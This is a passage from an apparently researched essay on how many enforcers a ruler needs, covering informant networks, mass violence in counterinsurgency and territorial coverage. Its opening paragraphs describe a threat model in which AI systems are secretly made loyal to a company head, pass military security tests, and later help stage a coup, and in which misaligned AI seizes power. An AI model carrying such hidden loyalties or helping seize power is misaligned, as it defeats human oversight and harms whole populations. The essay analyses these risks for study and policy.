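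A common reply is that machines would still need operators, technicians and commanders, who could also refuse. In Madagascar, a unit from the administrative and technical side of the army brought down a president. A technician who withholds spare parts or an operator who leaks a plan might disable far more force than one soldier who stays in the barracks. Duckwitz had no troops, but he greatly disrupted the deportation from Copenhagen.

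But a small staff is also easier to control. If one person in a thousand were willing to risk sabotage, there would be 300 such people among 300,000 human enforcers, but only 10 among 10,000 technicians. The ruler could pay the smaller group lavishly, as Venezuela did with its generals, and watch each member closely. The staff's ability to check the ruler depends on how much of the work still needs people, and on whether the ruler can replace them as quickly as Beijing replaced Xu. If AI could also maintain and command the machines, as Forethought supposes, the staff would have little of that ability left.

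The other reply is that an obedient machine obeys whoever controls its software, who may not be the ruler. Forethought takes this possibility as seriously as the first. The head of an AI company could order the AI systems that had replaced its staff to make the next generation secretly loyal to the company's head. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which would end up designing or running military robots. The robots could pass the army's security tests and follow the president's orders for years before helping the company's head stage a coup. Forethought also considers AI systems with aims that nobody intended, which might help a ruler seize power and later take it for themselves.

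This gives a ruler good reason to distrust a robot army, but it doesn't restore the check that human soldiers provided. A population gains little if a company's chief executive can overrule the president but answers to nobody. Soldiers are a check partly because there are so many of them, with different loyalties and relatives. To recover some of that variety, Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A ruler who feared betrayal might split the contracts to protect himself, much as Maduro set a militia beside the army. Each supplier would then have its own engineers, who might refuse to send the next update.

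## Informants as uncounted enforcers

Force ratios leave out many of the people who help a ruler keep control, including informants, who are civilians who secretly report on others to the security service. Informants are unarmed and cannot make arrests, but they tell the police whom to arrest, so a government with enough of them can manage with fewer people in uniform.

East Germany is the best-documented case, because protesters occupied the offices of its secret police in late 1989 and saved many of the files. The political scientist Minxin Pei told Kuo (2024), in *‘The Sentinel State’*, that the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff. The Bundesarchiv's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS* puts the number of informants in 1989 at about 189,000. In a population of about 16.5 million, that is 5.5 staff and 11.5 informants per thousand people, or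 17 together. This total is close to the rule of twenty, and it excludes the ordinary police and the hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops in the country.

The invented country of 50 million has 300,000 enforcers, or 6 per thousand people. Informants at the East German density would add 575,000 helpers and raise the ratio to 17.5 per thousand.

Counting each informant as one enforcer exaggerates how much work informants did, because they kept their ordinary jobs. If each spent two hours a week on meetings and reports, the 189,000 informants did the work of about 9,500 full-time employees. That adds only 0.6 enforcers per thousand people, rather than 11.5. But their hours are a poor measure of their value, because an informant already had the trust of friends and colleagues, which a police officer might never win.

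### How many informants the Stasi had

Until 2008 the usual estimate was 174,000. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported the higher total when the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs published it. The Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records, lists 173,000 informants for the domestic departments, plus 13,400 in East Germany and 1,550 in West Germany for the foreign intelligence branch. The older estimate seems to cover only the domestic departments, which probably explains most of the difference.

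Many people on the register did little or nothing. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk questioned whether the informant total should include two large categories: people who lent the Stasi a flat or an address for secret meetings, and "societal collaborators", loyal citizens who often dealt with the Stasi much as any official would. *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014), a report by the BStU, the agency then in charge of the files, examined samples of both. About half of the 502 usable files on meeting places covered premises that Stasi staff had arranged for themselves, with no informant involved. By 1988, however, the Stasi had apparently moved most such files into a separate category, so they probably did not inflate the total much. Of 144 societal collaborators in the Nordhausen area, 51 reported only on matters at work, and the files of 13 others contained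 no reports.

The agency kept both categories in the total but warned that the Stasi's statistics were counts of files, many of which went untouched for long periods. Fewer than 189,000 people were therefore actually reporting in 1989, though nobody knows how many fewer.

A much higher and widely repeated figure, one informer for every 6.5 East Germans, comes from John Koehler's 1999 book on the Stasi. Kirkus Reviews' *STASI* gives two of the book's other ratios, one full-time officer for every 166 citizens and one officer or regular informer for every 66. Getting from 66 to 6.5 requires guessing how many people informed occasionally. The 6.5 figure implies about 2.5 million informers, four times the roughly 620,000 the Stasi had in its entire history, so it is not comparable with counts of registered informants.

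### Officers, informants and their reports

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that Stasi officers chose whom to recruit and generally turned volunteers away. They wanted people who could report on their own friends, colleagues and neighbours while living as before. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, in the 1950s and 1960s an officer first vetted the candidate in secret. The recruit then usually signed a pledge and picked a cover name, and the officer wrote a detailed report on the recruitment.

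Most Stasi informants cooperated out of conviction, fewer for money, and fewer still because of blackmail. More than half belonged to the ruling party. The Bundesarchiv also lists a sense of duty, self-importance, fear of reprisals, hope of a better career and, among the young, a longing for recognition. Much of this evidence comes from the Stasi's own files, and officers may have preferred to record conviction over pressure.

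Stasi informants typically served six to ten years or longer. *The Stasi Files Unveiled* estimates that about 10% left each year, so the Stasi had to recruit 17,000 to 19,000 new ones a year to keep the network the same size.

Informants also took up a lot of officers' time. Officers met each one regularly in secret. They also had to write periodic assessments of every informant's honesty, political attitudes and attachment to the Stasi, according to its own dictionary, the *Wörterbuch der politisch-operativen Arbeit* (1985). The Stasi-Mediathek reports that 12,000 to 13,000 officers ran informants at the end of the Stasi's existence, or about 15 informants each. The branch that watched the armed forces had about 1,100 posts for officers who ran informants, and 22,585 informants among nearly 300,000 soldiers and civilian staff, or about 20 informants per officer.

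If an officer meets each of 15 informants every three weeks, and each meeting takes half a day including preparation and the report, the meetings fill half of the working week. With 30 informants, they would fill the whole week and leave the officer no time to check the information or act on it. Some informants supervised others, which reduced the officers' workload, but the untouched files suggest that officers had more informants than they could use. At 15 per officer, the invented country's 575,000 informants would need about 38,000 case officers.

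The Stasi used the reports to tell party leaders about the public mood, to prepare arrests, and to deny people university places or promotions. Dissidents' families often suffered too. The Stasi also used what it called *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition", against people it regarded as enemies. Officers spread half-true stories that destroyed reputations and friendships. Few informants were close to such targets. In December 1988, about 3,900 informants, or one in fifty, were in the category for those who worked directly on suspected enemies.

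### The Gestapo, the KGB and China

Nazi Germany's secret police, the Gestapo, had only about one officer for every 2,000 people by Koehler's count. It relied heavily on voluntary denunciations, often prompted by private quarrels. Denouncers cost the police almost nothing and do not appear in any count of informants. But the police learn only what people choose to bring them, and someone with a grudge may lie. The Stasi could ask particular informants specific questions, which is partly why it needed so many more staff.

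Koehler puts the Soviet KGB's full-time staff at 480,000 for 280 million people, or one for every 583. (The review prints 5,830, evidently a slip.) Pei estimates that China's main domestic secret police force has about 100,000 agents. In the China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimates that 0.7 to 1.1% of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, are general informants, most of them unpaid.

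| Service | Full-time staff per 1,000 | Informants per 1,000 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stasi, 1989 | 5.5 | 11.5 | All staff; all registered informants, including inactive ones |
| Gestapo | 0.5 | No figure | Officers; no denouncers |
| KGB | 1.7 | No figure | All full-time staff; no informants |
| China, recent | 0.07 | 7–11 | Domestic secret police; general informants, without those the police recruit |

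The Stasi's figure of 5.5 per thousand people includes foreign intelligence officers, guards and technicians, so comparing it with China's 0.07 overstates the difference. The Stasi's case officers alone numbered about 0.8 per thousand, still roughly ten times China's density. China also has about two million uniformed police, or 1.4 per thousand, a lower rate than the United States had in the 1990s.

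Pei explains that China spreads the work across universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees, many of which pay for their own security staff. Communist Party committees at every level coordinate them. His informant total is a rough estimate from local government yearbooks, and the governments that disclose such numbers may not be typical. If the total is about right, China has nearly as many informants per inhabitant as East Germany had, despite all its cameras. The total excludes informants who work for the police.

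### What surveillance did to trust and protest

As with troop numbers, the number of informants in a place was not random, because the Stasi may have recruited more people where residents were already hostile. The East German government decided almost everything centrally, but each of the Stasi's district offices set its own strategy, so neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border could have very different numbers of informants. Lichter and colleagues compared such neighbours. They also predicted each county's informant density from the average in the rest of its district, which removes the influence of the county's own reasons for having more informants.

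One study of Stasi informants counted only those who actively spied for a county's Stasi offices. They made up 0.38% of the average county's population, ranging from 0.12% to 1.03%. The study used a household survey that began in East Germany in 1990 to track people by where they had lived just before the Berlin Wall fell. An increase of one standard deviation in informant density (0.14 percentage points, or more than a third of the average) lowered trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also cut monthly income by 84 euros, raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points, and reduced political interest and engagement.

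The comparison would mislead if something else changed at the district borders. The government had drawn the districts partly around industries such as mining and textiles, so Lichter and colleagues adjusted for industry, as well as for the strength of the 1953 uprising and for voting in 1933. The effects were larger at borders that cut through an old province, where people on both sides shared a history. That makes older regional differences a less likely explanation. But the survey measured trust in strangers years after the Stasi had gone, so it does not show how far friends distrusted each other under surveillance, or whether informants prevented any protests.

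In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2022) counted secret police officers in 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, a region in the south of communist Poland. They also counted 276 protests linked to the Solidarity trade union between 1980 and 1986. In their simplest model, each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest. Municipalities with more officers also had less sabotage, which they measured by how little people produced during officially voluntary Saturday work.

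The regime may have sent officers where it expected trouble. To get around this, Hager and Krakowski used the Catholic priests the secret police had turned into spies in the early years of communist rule. The Church decided where priests went, usually to fill a vacancy, so chance largely determined whether a town had a priest the police could compromise. Towns with such priests later had more secret police officers, for reasons that arguably had little to do with how rebellious the town was.

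In a correction under the same title, Hager and Krakowski (2024) fixed errors in this part of the analysis. With control variables properly included, the estimated effect on protest fell to 0.04 standard deviations per officer, with a standard error of 0.05 and a 95% range of about −0.06 to 0.14. The corrected model therefore does not show that surveillance provoked protest, nor does it suggest that surveillance deterred much protest. The effect on sabotage remained.

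Dissidents' testimonies suggest why surveillance may have failed to deter protest. Many associated surveillance with anger. Distrust also gave people a reason to prove which side they were on, and one dissident suspected of spying went on a public hunger strike to clear his name. Protest probably worked better as proof of loyalty in Poland than it would have elsewhere, because more than a quarter of Poles belonged to Solidarity in 1981 and could show their loyalty by striking with it.

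### Why the informants did not save East Germany

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities had assembled a large force but did not use it against the march, and the demonstrations grew. The Wall fell a month later. Before the end of the year, protesters were occupying Stasi offices while officers tried to destroy the files.

Informants are most useful to a ruler while opponents are few, because the police can then deal with them one at a time. Pei calls this preventive repression and contrasts it with using force against open resistance, which may fail because soldiers refuse orders. By October 1989 the East German leadership faced open resistance from tens of thousands of people, most of whom had never been active in the opposition, so a list of known dissidents was little help. Being on a list also became less frightening once people saw that the state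 was not punishing the marchers.

It is harder to say how much the informants had done to keep the country quiet until then. East Germany went 36 years without another revolt on the scale of June 1953, but the informants were not the only reason. Soviet troops had put down that revolt, and from 1961 the Wall kept people from leaving. The number of informants also grew in times of crisis, so a dense network was partly a sign of how worried the leadership was. By the mid-1970s, when détente had brought more contact with the West, the Stasi had over 200,000 informants, more than when the state collapsed.

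### What cameras and software could replace

Facial recognition can identify people at a protest without informants in the crowd. The best-known study of its effects is "AI-tocracy" (2023), by Martin Beraja and three other economists. They combined records of 9,267 instances of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*. Local authorities bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. Places that bought more had less unrest afterward, according to IEEE Spectrum's *China’s AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*.

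This is evidence that the technology helps a government that already has police and informants, but not that cameras could replace them, because every Chinese city in the data had both. The unrest data come from news reports, which are incomplete because China censors its press. Pei adds that purchase records show what equipment the authorities have but very little about how they use it.

More recent accounts describe broader surveillance systems that still include people. The National Endowment for Democracy (2025) reports that China has moved beyond face-recognition cameras to "city brains", which pool data from across a city. Gleiman and colleagues find that Beijing combined digital and human monitoring in Tibet, Xinjiang and Hong Kong. They expect that Beijing would try to take over or replace digital networks in an occupied Taiwan, and might identify a resistance movement before it formed.

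Pei thinks Chinese surveillance depends mainly on labour and organisation. People can evade cameras and phone tracking, so local officials and informants still do most of the checking on where particular people are. He said this in early 2024, and software has since become much better at analysing private messages and recorded conversations, so it can now detect some of what only an informant could once report.

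Software could also ease the shortage of officers' time that limited the Stasi. If it compared reports and drafted assessments so that one officer could handle 150 informants instead of 15, the invented country would need 3,800 case officers rather than 38,000. Automation would then make informants more useful, and a ruler might want more of them.

Fear of informants also makes people wonder about the friend they are talking to, while people who fear cameras can meet somewhere private and talk freely. A phone that listens may make the room unsafe without giving the people in it a reason to suspect each other. Software that posed as members of an online group might bring back some of that suspicion, at least among people who have never met, but this is conjecture. Losing the distrust might not matter much to a ruler, if the Polish dissidents are a guide.

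China still uses people for close surveillance. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities sometimes assign a team of five to watch one person. Pei estimates that 7.3 to 12.7 million people are on the two main watch lists. Assigning a team of five to each of them would take 37 to 64 million people. Pei thinks that unrest among another 1% of the population could overwhelm the system.

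## Mass violence and control with small forces

There is little evidence that indiscriminate violence lets a ruler control a country with far fewer enforcers than the usual ratios suggest. A ruler might try to frighten whole communities into obedience because close surveillance takes a lot of labour. Such violence has sometimes reduced rebel attacks, mainly where rebels had little outside help, but most governments that won with it also had a large army or many local helpers.

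### How fear could replace presence

The invented country's rebellious region of ten million people would need 200,000 enforcers under the rule of twenty. If destroying a few towns frightened nine-tenths of those people into refusing the rebels any help, the government would have to garrison only the remaining million, which would take 20,000 enforcers. Killing or expelling people could shrink the task further, because the government would no longer have to police them and the rebels would lose the food, taxes and recruits those people supplied.

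*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) suggests that shelling can also turn residents against the rebels. In several wars, villagers petitioned rebels to stop fighting nearby, went over to the government together or formed militias to keep the rebels out. They blamed the rebels for drawing fire and being unable to protect them from it. Rebels who depend on such villagers may have to attack less often. If this happens regularly, it would help explain why armies keep using a method that most scholars consider counterproductive.

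The usual objection to mass violence is that it gives villagers less reason to obey. Suppose someone who helps the rebels has a 10% chance of being killed by the government, and someone who stays out of the war has a 1% chance. If the government bombs the village instead, both might face a 10% chance. If the rebels can then halve the risk for their helpers with shelters and warnings, helping them becomes safer than staying out.

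Bombing therefore gives a single villager little reason to obey. It can still give the village as a whole a reason to drive the rebels out, but only if the villagers are able to. Whether they were able to explains much of the disagreement between the studies.

### Shelled villages in Chechnya

Lyall studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on populated places in Chechnya between June 2000 and December 2005. The strikes killed at least 265 people and wounded 368. The guns at two bases could reach 147 settlements and hit 73 of them at least once.

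Armies usually shell the places where rebels are strongest, which makes the effect of shelling hard to isolate. In Chechnya the choice of target was close to random. Of the two bases that shelled villages, one fired at irregular times and places as a matter of doctrine, to make all movement dangerous. Much of the fire from the other was accidental or the work of drunken soldiers. A village's size, poverty and altitude were only slightly better than a coin toss at predicting whether it would be shelled.

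Lyall paired each strike with a similar village that the Russians did not shell at that time, and counted rebel attacks in both for 90 days before and after. Attacks in the shelled villages fell from an average of 2.11 to 1.50. In the comparison villages they fell from 2.15 to 2.05. Subtracting the second change from the first gives the estimated effect:

(1.50 − 2.11) − (2.05 − 2.15) = −0.51 attacks

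That is a reduction of 24%. Attacks did not rise in neighbouring villages, so the rebels do not seem to have simply moved there. They could have retaliated further away or after the 90 days. Lyall found that a first attack after a strike was most likely within two weeks, which makes a long delay less plausible. But he cannot tell from his data whether the shelling created recruits who fought years later, and he warns against drawing conclusions about who wins wars from a 90-day comparison. He also could not test whether a gentler approach would have reduced attacks more, because Russia did not try one.

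The study also cannot show that shelling replaces soldiers, because the shelling reduced attacks in territory that Russia was already occupying heavily. Russia had nearly 80,000 soldiers in Chechnya, and they were searching the shelled and comparison villages at about the same rate. Kneece and colleagues count 116 enforcers per thousand people in the area of operations during the second Chechen war, the third-highest density among their 41 campaigns, after Dhofar and Cambodia. Lyall reports that only 500 to 750 active rebels remained by 2005, so there were more than a hundred Russian soldiers for each rebel.

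### Bombed hamlets in South Vietnam

The evidence from Vietnam points the other way. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) followed more than 10,000 South Vietnamese hamlets from July to December 1969. American advisers had answered questions about each hamlet, and their answers placed it on a five-point scale from full government control to full control by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. The study used pilots' reports to identify where bombs fell.

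American aircraft bombed hamlets under full Viet Cong control about ten times as often as those under full government control, so simply comparing bombed hamlets with the rest would be useless. Kocher and colleagues compared hamlets that had the same control rating in July. Among hamlets the Viet Cong mostly controlled, nearly half of those not bombed in September had moved towards the government by December, compared with 39% of the bombed ones. Among hamlets the Viet Cong fully controlled, 74% of the bombed ones stayed that way, compared with 51% of the unbombed ones.

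The bombed hamlets might have been harder to control in ways the July rating missed. Kocher and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching similar hamlets and by using rebel control in July and August to predict the bombing in September. Both methods gave the same answer. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, object to the second method because it works only if earlier rebel strength had no separate effect on later control, which is unlikely.

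Dell and Querubin found a better source of chance variation in how the American military's computer rounded hamlets' security scores. An algorithm combined the answers to 169 questions into a score between 1 and 5, but the computer printed only the nearest whole number. Hamlets that scored 2.49 and 2.51 were almost equally secure, but appeared as a 2 and a 3. Planners used the printed number when they chose targets, and hamlets just below a cut-off received more bombs. Differences that later emerged between hamlets just above and just below a cut-off are therefore probably due to the bombing.

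They estimate the effect of going from no bombing to the average amount:

| Outcome | Change in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The village has a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | +27 |
| The Viet Cong's political organisation is active | +25 |
| The Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| The local government collects taxes | −25 |
| Residents have access to a primary school | −16 |

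The first of these effects is very large, since only 38% of the villages in the sample had a guerrilla squad. Dell and Querubin found little migration, although some American strategists had hoped that bombing would drive villagers into the cities, where the government could control them more easily.

They also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. On one side, the US Marines placed soldiers in villages and paid for development projects, while on the other, the US Army relied more on raids and heavy firepower. Hamlets on the Marines' side had fewer Viet Cong attacks, and people there thought better of the South Vietnamese government. This comparison is weaker than the one based on rounding because the two services may have differed in other ways that mattered.

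The South Vietnamese government's side was not short of enforcers during the bombing either. In 1969 it had 91 per thousand people, about the same as Russia later had across Chechnya. Kocher and colleagues cite an estimate that military operations killed 300,000 South Vietnamese civilians between 1965 and 1974.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because Lyall counted attacks, while Kocher and colleagues measured control. Rebels have little reason to attack in a village they fully control, so a fall in attacks can mean that they are losing or that they have already won. But the choice of measure cannot explain the whole difference, because Dell and Querubin measured both attacks and control and found that bombing made both worse for the government.

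The rebels also differed. Chechen fighters mostly belonged to small groups based in their own villages, where neighbours could put pressure on them. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and support from North Vietnam, so a village that wanted them to leave had little chance of forcing them out. Kocher and colleagues suggest this explanation, which fits the logic of collective punishment, but two wars are too few to confirm it.

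A wider comparison by RAND also points to outside support. In *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* (2010), Christopher Paul, Colin Clarke and Beth Grill compared the 30 most recent insurgencies that had ended by then, of which governments had won eight. They recorded whether each government combined escalating repression with collective punishment in the decisive phase of the war:

| Government's method in the decisive phase | Won | Lost |
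|---|---|---|
| Escalating repression and collective punishment | 2 | 18 |
| Not both | 6 | 4 |

Governments that used both won 10% of the time, compared with 60% for the others. Some of this gap probably arises because governments turn to repression when they are already losing. But in 14 of the 22 defeats, repression had earlier given the government the upper hand for a time. Repression would have looked successful in a study of only those months, which is a good reason to be cautious about any result measured over only 90 days.

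The two repressive governments that won were Turkey, against Kurdish rebels, and Croatia, against Serb rebels. Most people in the area of conflict opposed both governments, but both cut the rebels off from much of their money, weapons, recruits and sanctuary. All eight winning governments did this to a degree that none of the 22 losers matched. Such a clean split in 30 cases may partly reflect where the researchers set the threshold. Still, governments in Moldova, Rwanda and Tajikistan had majority support in the area of conflict and lost to rebels whose supplies came mainly from abroad.

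The South African War of 1899 to 1902 is the classic case of removing a population. When the Boers, the descendants of mostly Dutch settlers, turned to guerrilla warfare, the British burned their farms and moved civilians into camps. About 28,000 Boers, most of them children, died in the camps, and at least 14,000 Black Africans died in separate ones. The Boers surrendered in May 1902. The political scientist Alexander Downes, whose *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008) covers the campaign, argues that such violence can defeat guerrillas when their supporters are few, the territory is small and no outside power supplies them. The Boers were few and isolated, but their territory was large.

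Britain needed an enormous army to do this, with about 250,000 soldiers in South Africa at the peak, or roughly one for every Boer man, woman and child in the two republics. The republics had about 1.7 million inhabitants of all races, so if all the soldiers were there, the force came to about 150 per thousand inhabitants. If only half were there, the density was still nearly four times the rule of twenty. Britain also had to offer the Boers money for rebuilding and a promise of self-government before they would sign a peace.

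Emptying the countryside failed in Afghanistan. In the 1980s, Soviet and Afghan government forces drove about five million people, roughly a third of the population, into Pakistan and Iran. The rebels recruited and trained among the refugees, whom the government could not reach. The government no longer had to police these people, but it still had to fight many of them, now armed with foreign weapons.

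Some theorists suggest that moderate violence provokes people but extreme violence crushes them. *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki, 2025) expresses this idea in equations for how two sides wear each other down. In one version, rebel recruitment rises with harm to civilians and then levels off. In another, it peaks and then falls as survivors run short or turn against the rebels. Such a peak is mathematically coherent, but the shape of the curve is assumed, not estimated from data. The model therefore cannot show whether a peak exists in practice or how many people a government would have to kill to get past it.

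### Brutal campaigns with few enforcers

A brutal campaign can have a high or a low density, and so can a restrained one. Dhofar had the highest density in the data of Kneece and colleagues, 270 per thousand, and they credit the victory there to a strategy of winning over the population. To test whether brutality saves manpower, one has to look at governments that killed many people and had few enforcers. In this table the densities and results come from Kneece and colleagues. Lyall gives the number of deaths for Chechnya, and the others are common estimates, all of them rough:

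| Campaign | Per 1,000, whole country | Per 1,000, area of operations | Government's result | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, 1960–1996 | 7 | 22 | Won | 200,000, mostly civilians |
| Algeria, 1992–1999 | 10 | 11 | Won | 100,000–200,000, civilians and fighters |
| Uganda, 1979–1986 | 3 | 5 | Lost | 100,000 or more, mostly civilians |
| Afghanistan, 1979–1989 | 17 | 28 | Lost | 500,000–2 million, mostly civilians |
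| Chechnya, 1999–2004 | 90 | 116 | Won | 15,000–25,000 civilians |

The wars in Guatemala and Chechnya each killed about 2% of the population, but Russia had thirteen times as many enforcers per inhabitant in Chechnya as the government had in Guatemala. If terror were a reliable substitute for large forces, Russia could have sent far fewer soldiers.

Guatemala is the best case for the claim. Its military government defeated a decades-long rebellion with only 7 enforcers per thousand people at the force's peak in 1992. The army was smaller in the early 1980s, when the worst killing took place. A UN-backed truth commission later attributed 93% of the abuses it documented to the state and its paramilitary allies, and found that most victims were Indigenous Maya.

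But the Guatemalan army also forced rural men into civil patrols, which watched their own villages and sometimes took part in massacres. At their height the patrols had about 900,000 members in a country of some seven million people, or nearly 130 per thousand. Most were poorly armed, and many served only because refusing could get them killed, but they did much of the guarding and watching that soldiers would otherwise have done. The killing helped make this forced labour possible, so terror reduced the number of soldiers the government needed, but ruling the countryside still took many people.

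Algeria offers weaker support. The army cancelled an election in January 1992 that an Islamist party was about to win, and a long war followed. Security forces tortured prisoners and made thousands of people disappear, but Islamist groups also massacred villagers and lost much of their support as a result. The government armed local defence groups and offered amnesties to rebels who surrendered. In RAND's comparison, Algeria is one of the six winners that did not combine escalating repression with collective punishment in the decisive phase. The government won with 11 enforcers per thousand people in the area of operations, but it is hard to credit brutality with a victory that also involved amnesties and the rebels' own atrocities.

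Uganda's government had even fewer enforcers than Guatemala's. Its soldiers killed civilians on a huge scale in the Luwero district, north of the capital, where the rebels were based. The rebels still took the capital in January 1986. The government's force was both small and brutal because the army was weak and undisciplined, and the same may be true of many such governments.

The table leaves out any government that ended a revolt within weeks by destroying a town, as Syria's did in 1982.

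### Syria from 1982 to 2024

In February 1982, fighters of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, seized parts of the Syrian city of Hama. President Hafez al-Assad's army surrounded the city, shelled it and retook it in about a month. Most estimates of the dead range from 10,000 to 40,000, in a city of perhaps 200,000 to 250,000 people. Syria had no comparable uprising for the next 29 years, and mentioning Hama was enough to warn someone against opposing the government.

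This is probably the strongest evidence that fear can last, but it doesn't show that fear works with few enforcers. Accounts of the siege commonly put the government's force at 12,000 or more, about 50 per thousand residents. The government also kept a large army and several competing secret police services throughout the quiet decades. By 2011 its armed forces had about 300,000 people in a country of 21 million, or 14 per thousand, not counting police or informants. Nobody can tell how long the memory of Hama would have kept the country quiet without these forces.

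In March 2011 protests spread across Syria, and that July huge crowds gathered in Hama. Bashar al-Assad, president since 2000, responded with mass violence, as his father Hafez had in 1982, but this time the revolt grew. The 1982 rebels had been trapped in one city, whereas the 2011 protests took place in dozens of towns, and the armed groups that followed received money and weapons from abroad. Soldiers deserted in large numbers, and within a few years the army had lost about half its strength. The government survived with the help of Hezbollah from Lebanon, militias organised by Iran and, from September 2015, the Russian air force.

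The United Nations human rights office estimates that the war killed about 307,000 civilians in its first ten years. More than half of all Syrians left their homes, and about six million left the country. If removing people removed the need to police them, the remaining territory should have been much easier for the government to hold. It did regain most of the large cities. But as it retook rebel districts, it sent many of the defeated fighters and their families by bus to Idlib, a north-western province it did not control.

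On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham launched the final offensive from Idlib. They took Aleppo within days, Hama on 5 December and Damascus on 8 December, and Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia. His soldiers were badly paid and exhausted, and most abandoned their posts, although he had promised many of them a 50% pay rise that week. Of his allies, Hezbollah had just suffered heavy losses in a war with Israel, and Russia was occupied in Ukraine.

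The Assads held power for 42 years after destroying Hama, which a dictator might well consider a success, but they needed foreign forces to survive the last thirteen. Their government had killed hundreds of thousands of people, yet it lost the country in eleven days when that help weakened.

### What autonomous weapons might change

Syria's army shrank partly because conscripts did not want to shoot people like themselves. With weapons that could not desert, the government might have kept a full force after 2011 and not needed help from Hezbollah or Russia. Machines built to obey the ruler would also make threats more credible, because people in a rebellious town could no longer hope that the forces outside would hold their fire.

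Governments have also usually had an economic reason not to kill or expel the people they rule, because they need them as workers and taxpayers. If AI replaced much of the workforce too, as Forethought supposes, a ruler would lose far less by destroying a region, which is more troubling than any saving in soldiers.

But much of the evidence against indiscriminate violence has nothing to do with whether soldiers are willing to kill. The United States had enough aircrews to bomb South Vietnam for years. The bombing strengthened the Viet Cong because of what it did to the people below, and bombing by pilotless aircraft would presumably have had the same effect. Autonomous weapons also wouldn't, by themselves, stop supplies from crossing a border or find the people who had fled to a place like Idlib.

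A ruler also cannot govern a place through weapon strikes alone, and in South Vietnam the bombing made governing harder. To get anything from such a place besides an absence of resistance, the ruler would still need people or machines there to do ordinary police and administrative work.

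## Terrain, cities and the area to be covered

Ratios of enforcers to inhabitants do not reflect how far apart the inhabitants live. In sparsely populated areas, distance can push the number of enforcers needed far above twenty per thousand inhabitants. Distance matters much less in a city, because every police station has more people within reach than its officers can deal with.

### Lawrence's 600,000 soldiers

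The most famous estimate based on area comes from T. E. Lawrence, a British officer who advised the Arab forces in their revolt against Turkish rule during the First World War. While ill in March 1917, he began to work out how many soldiers the Turks would need to hold the Arab lands. In *The Evolution of a Revolt* (1920), he guessed the area at 140,000 square miles, or about 363,000 square kilometres. He thought that even with aeroplanes, guns and armoured trains, the Turks would need a fortified post of at least twenty men every four square miles. He put the total at 600,000 men. In the version of the passage that Robert Fisk quotes in *TE Lawrence had it right about Iraq*, Lawrence adds that the Turks had 100,000.

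Lawrence's total of 600,000 men does not match his own figures. At one post per four square miles, 140,000 square miles need 35,000 posts, and twenty men in each makes 700,000. A few lines later, he refers to "these hundred thousand square miles", which would need 500,000. His total would fit an area of 120,000 square miles. His later memoir, *Seven Pillars of Wisdom*, has the same mismatch and describes him "idly" trying out areas from 60,000 to 140,000 square miles, so he was probably rounding. By any of these three totals, the Turks had between a fifth and a seventh of the men they needed.

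The spacing of the posts matters much more than this slip, and Lawrence doesn't explain why he chose that spacing. A post at the centre of four square miles has to cover about 1.8 kilometres in every direction, a little over twenty minutes' walk. If each post could have covered forty square miles, 70,000 men would have been enough, and the Turks had more than that.

Although the Turks had far too few soldiers for the area, they had enough for the population under the rule of twenty per thousand. The memoir puts the active rebels at nearly 50,000, or about two in every hundred people, which implies a population of about 2.5 million. The rule would then require 50,000 soldiers. The Turks had 100,000, which would have been enough even for five million people.

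The Turks' defeat does little to confirm the larger number, because a British offensive in Palestine ended the war and Lawrence admits that the Arabs never got the chance to prove his theory. Erickson warns in *Wasp or Mosquito?* that popular beliefs about the revolt come largely from Lawrence and that Western historians have made too little use of the Turkish official histories.

The Turks in western Arabia also tried to hold only part of the area. After their advance on Mecca failed, Lawrence writes, they kept half of that army in trenches around Medina and spread the other half along the railway. Guarding a line takes far fewer people than covering the land on both sides of it, but the Turks gave up the desert. Arab raiders rode out of it on camels without warning, attacked the line between Medina and Damascus, and withdrew to where the Turks could not follow, according to Military History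 Online's *Forgotten Master*.

Lawrence's calculation also depends on how civilians behave. He expected rebellion in every square mile without a post because he assumed that nobody there would warn the Turks, and he lists such a population among the conditions a revolt needs. His raiders did not always rely on civilians to keep quiet. Before one attack on a railway station, they seized a shepherd boy whose goats had wandered towards their hiding place and kept him tied up overnight. If shepherds had regularly reported what they saw, each Turkish post could have watched far more than four square miles.

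### A simple coverage model

The reasoning behind Lawrence's estimate fits any territory:

enforcers needed = (total area ÷ area one post covers) × crew of each post

The area a post covers depends on what its crew has to do there. If they have to reach trouble within a set time, they cover a circle whose radius is their speed multiplied by that time:

area one post covers = π × (speed × time allowed)²

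The area a crew can cover grows with the square of its speed, so a crew that moves twice as fast covers four times the area, and the territory needs a quarter as many posts. The formula underestimates the number of posts needed, because roads bend and neighbouring circles have to overlap to leave no gaps.

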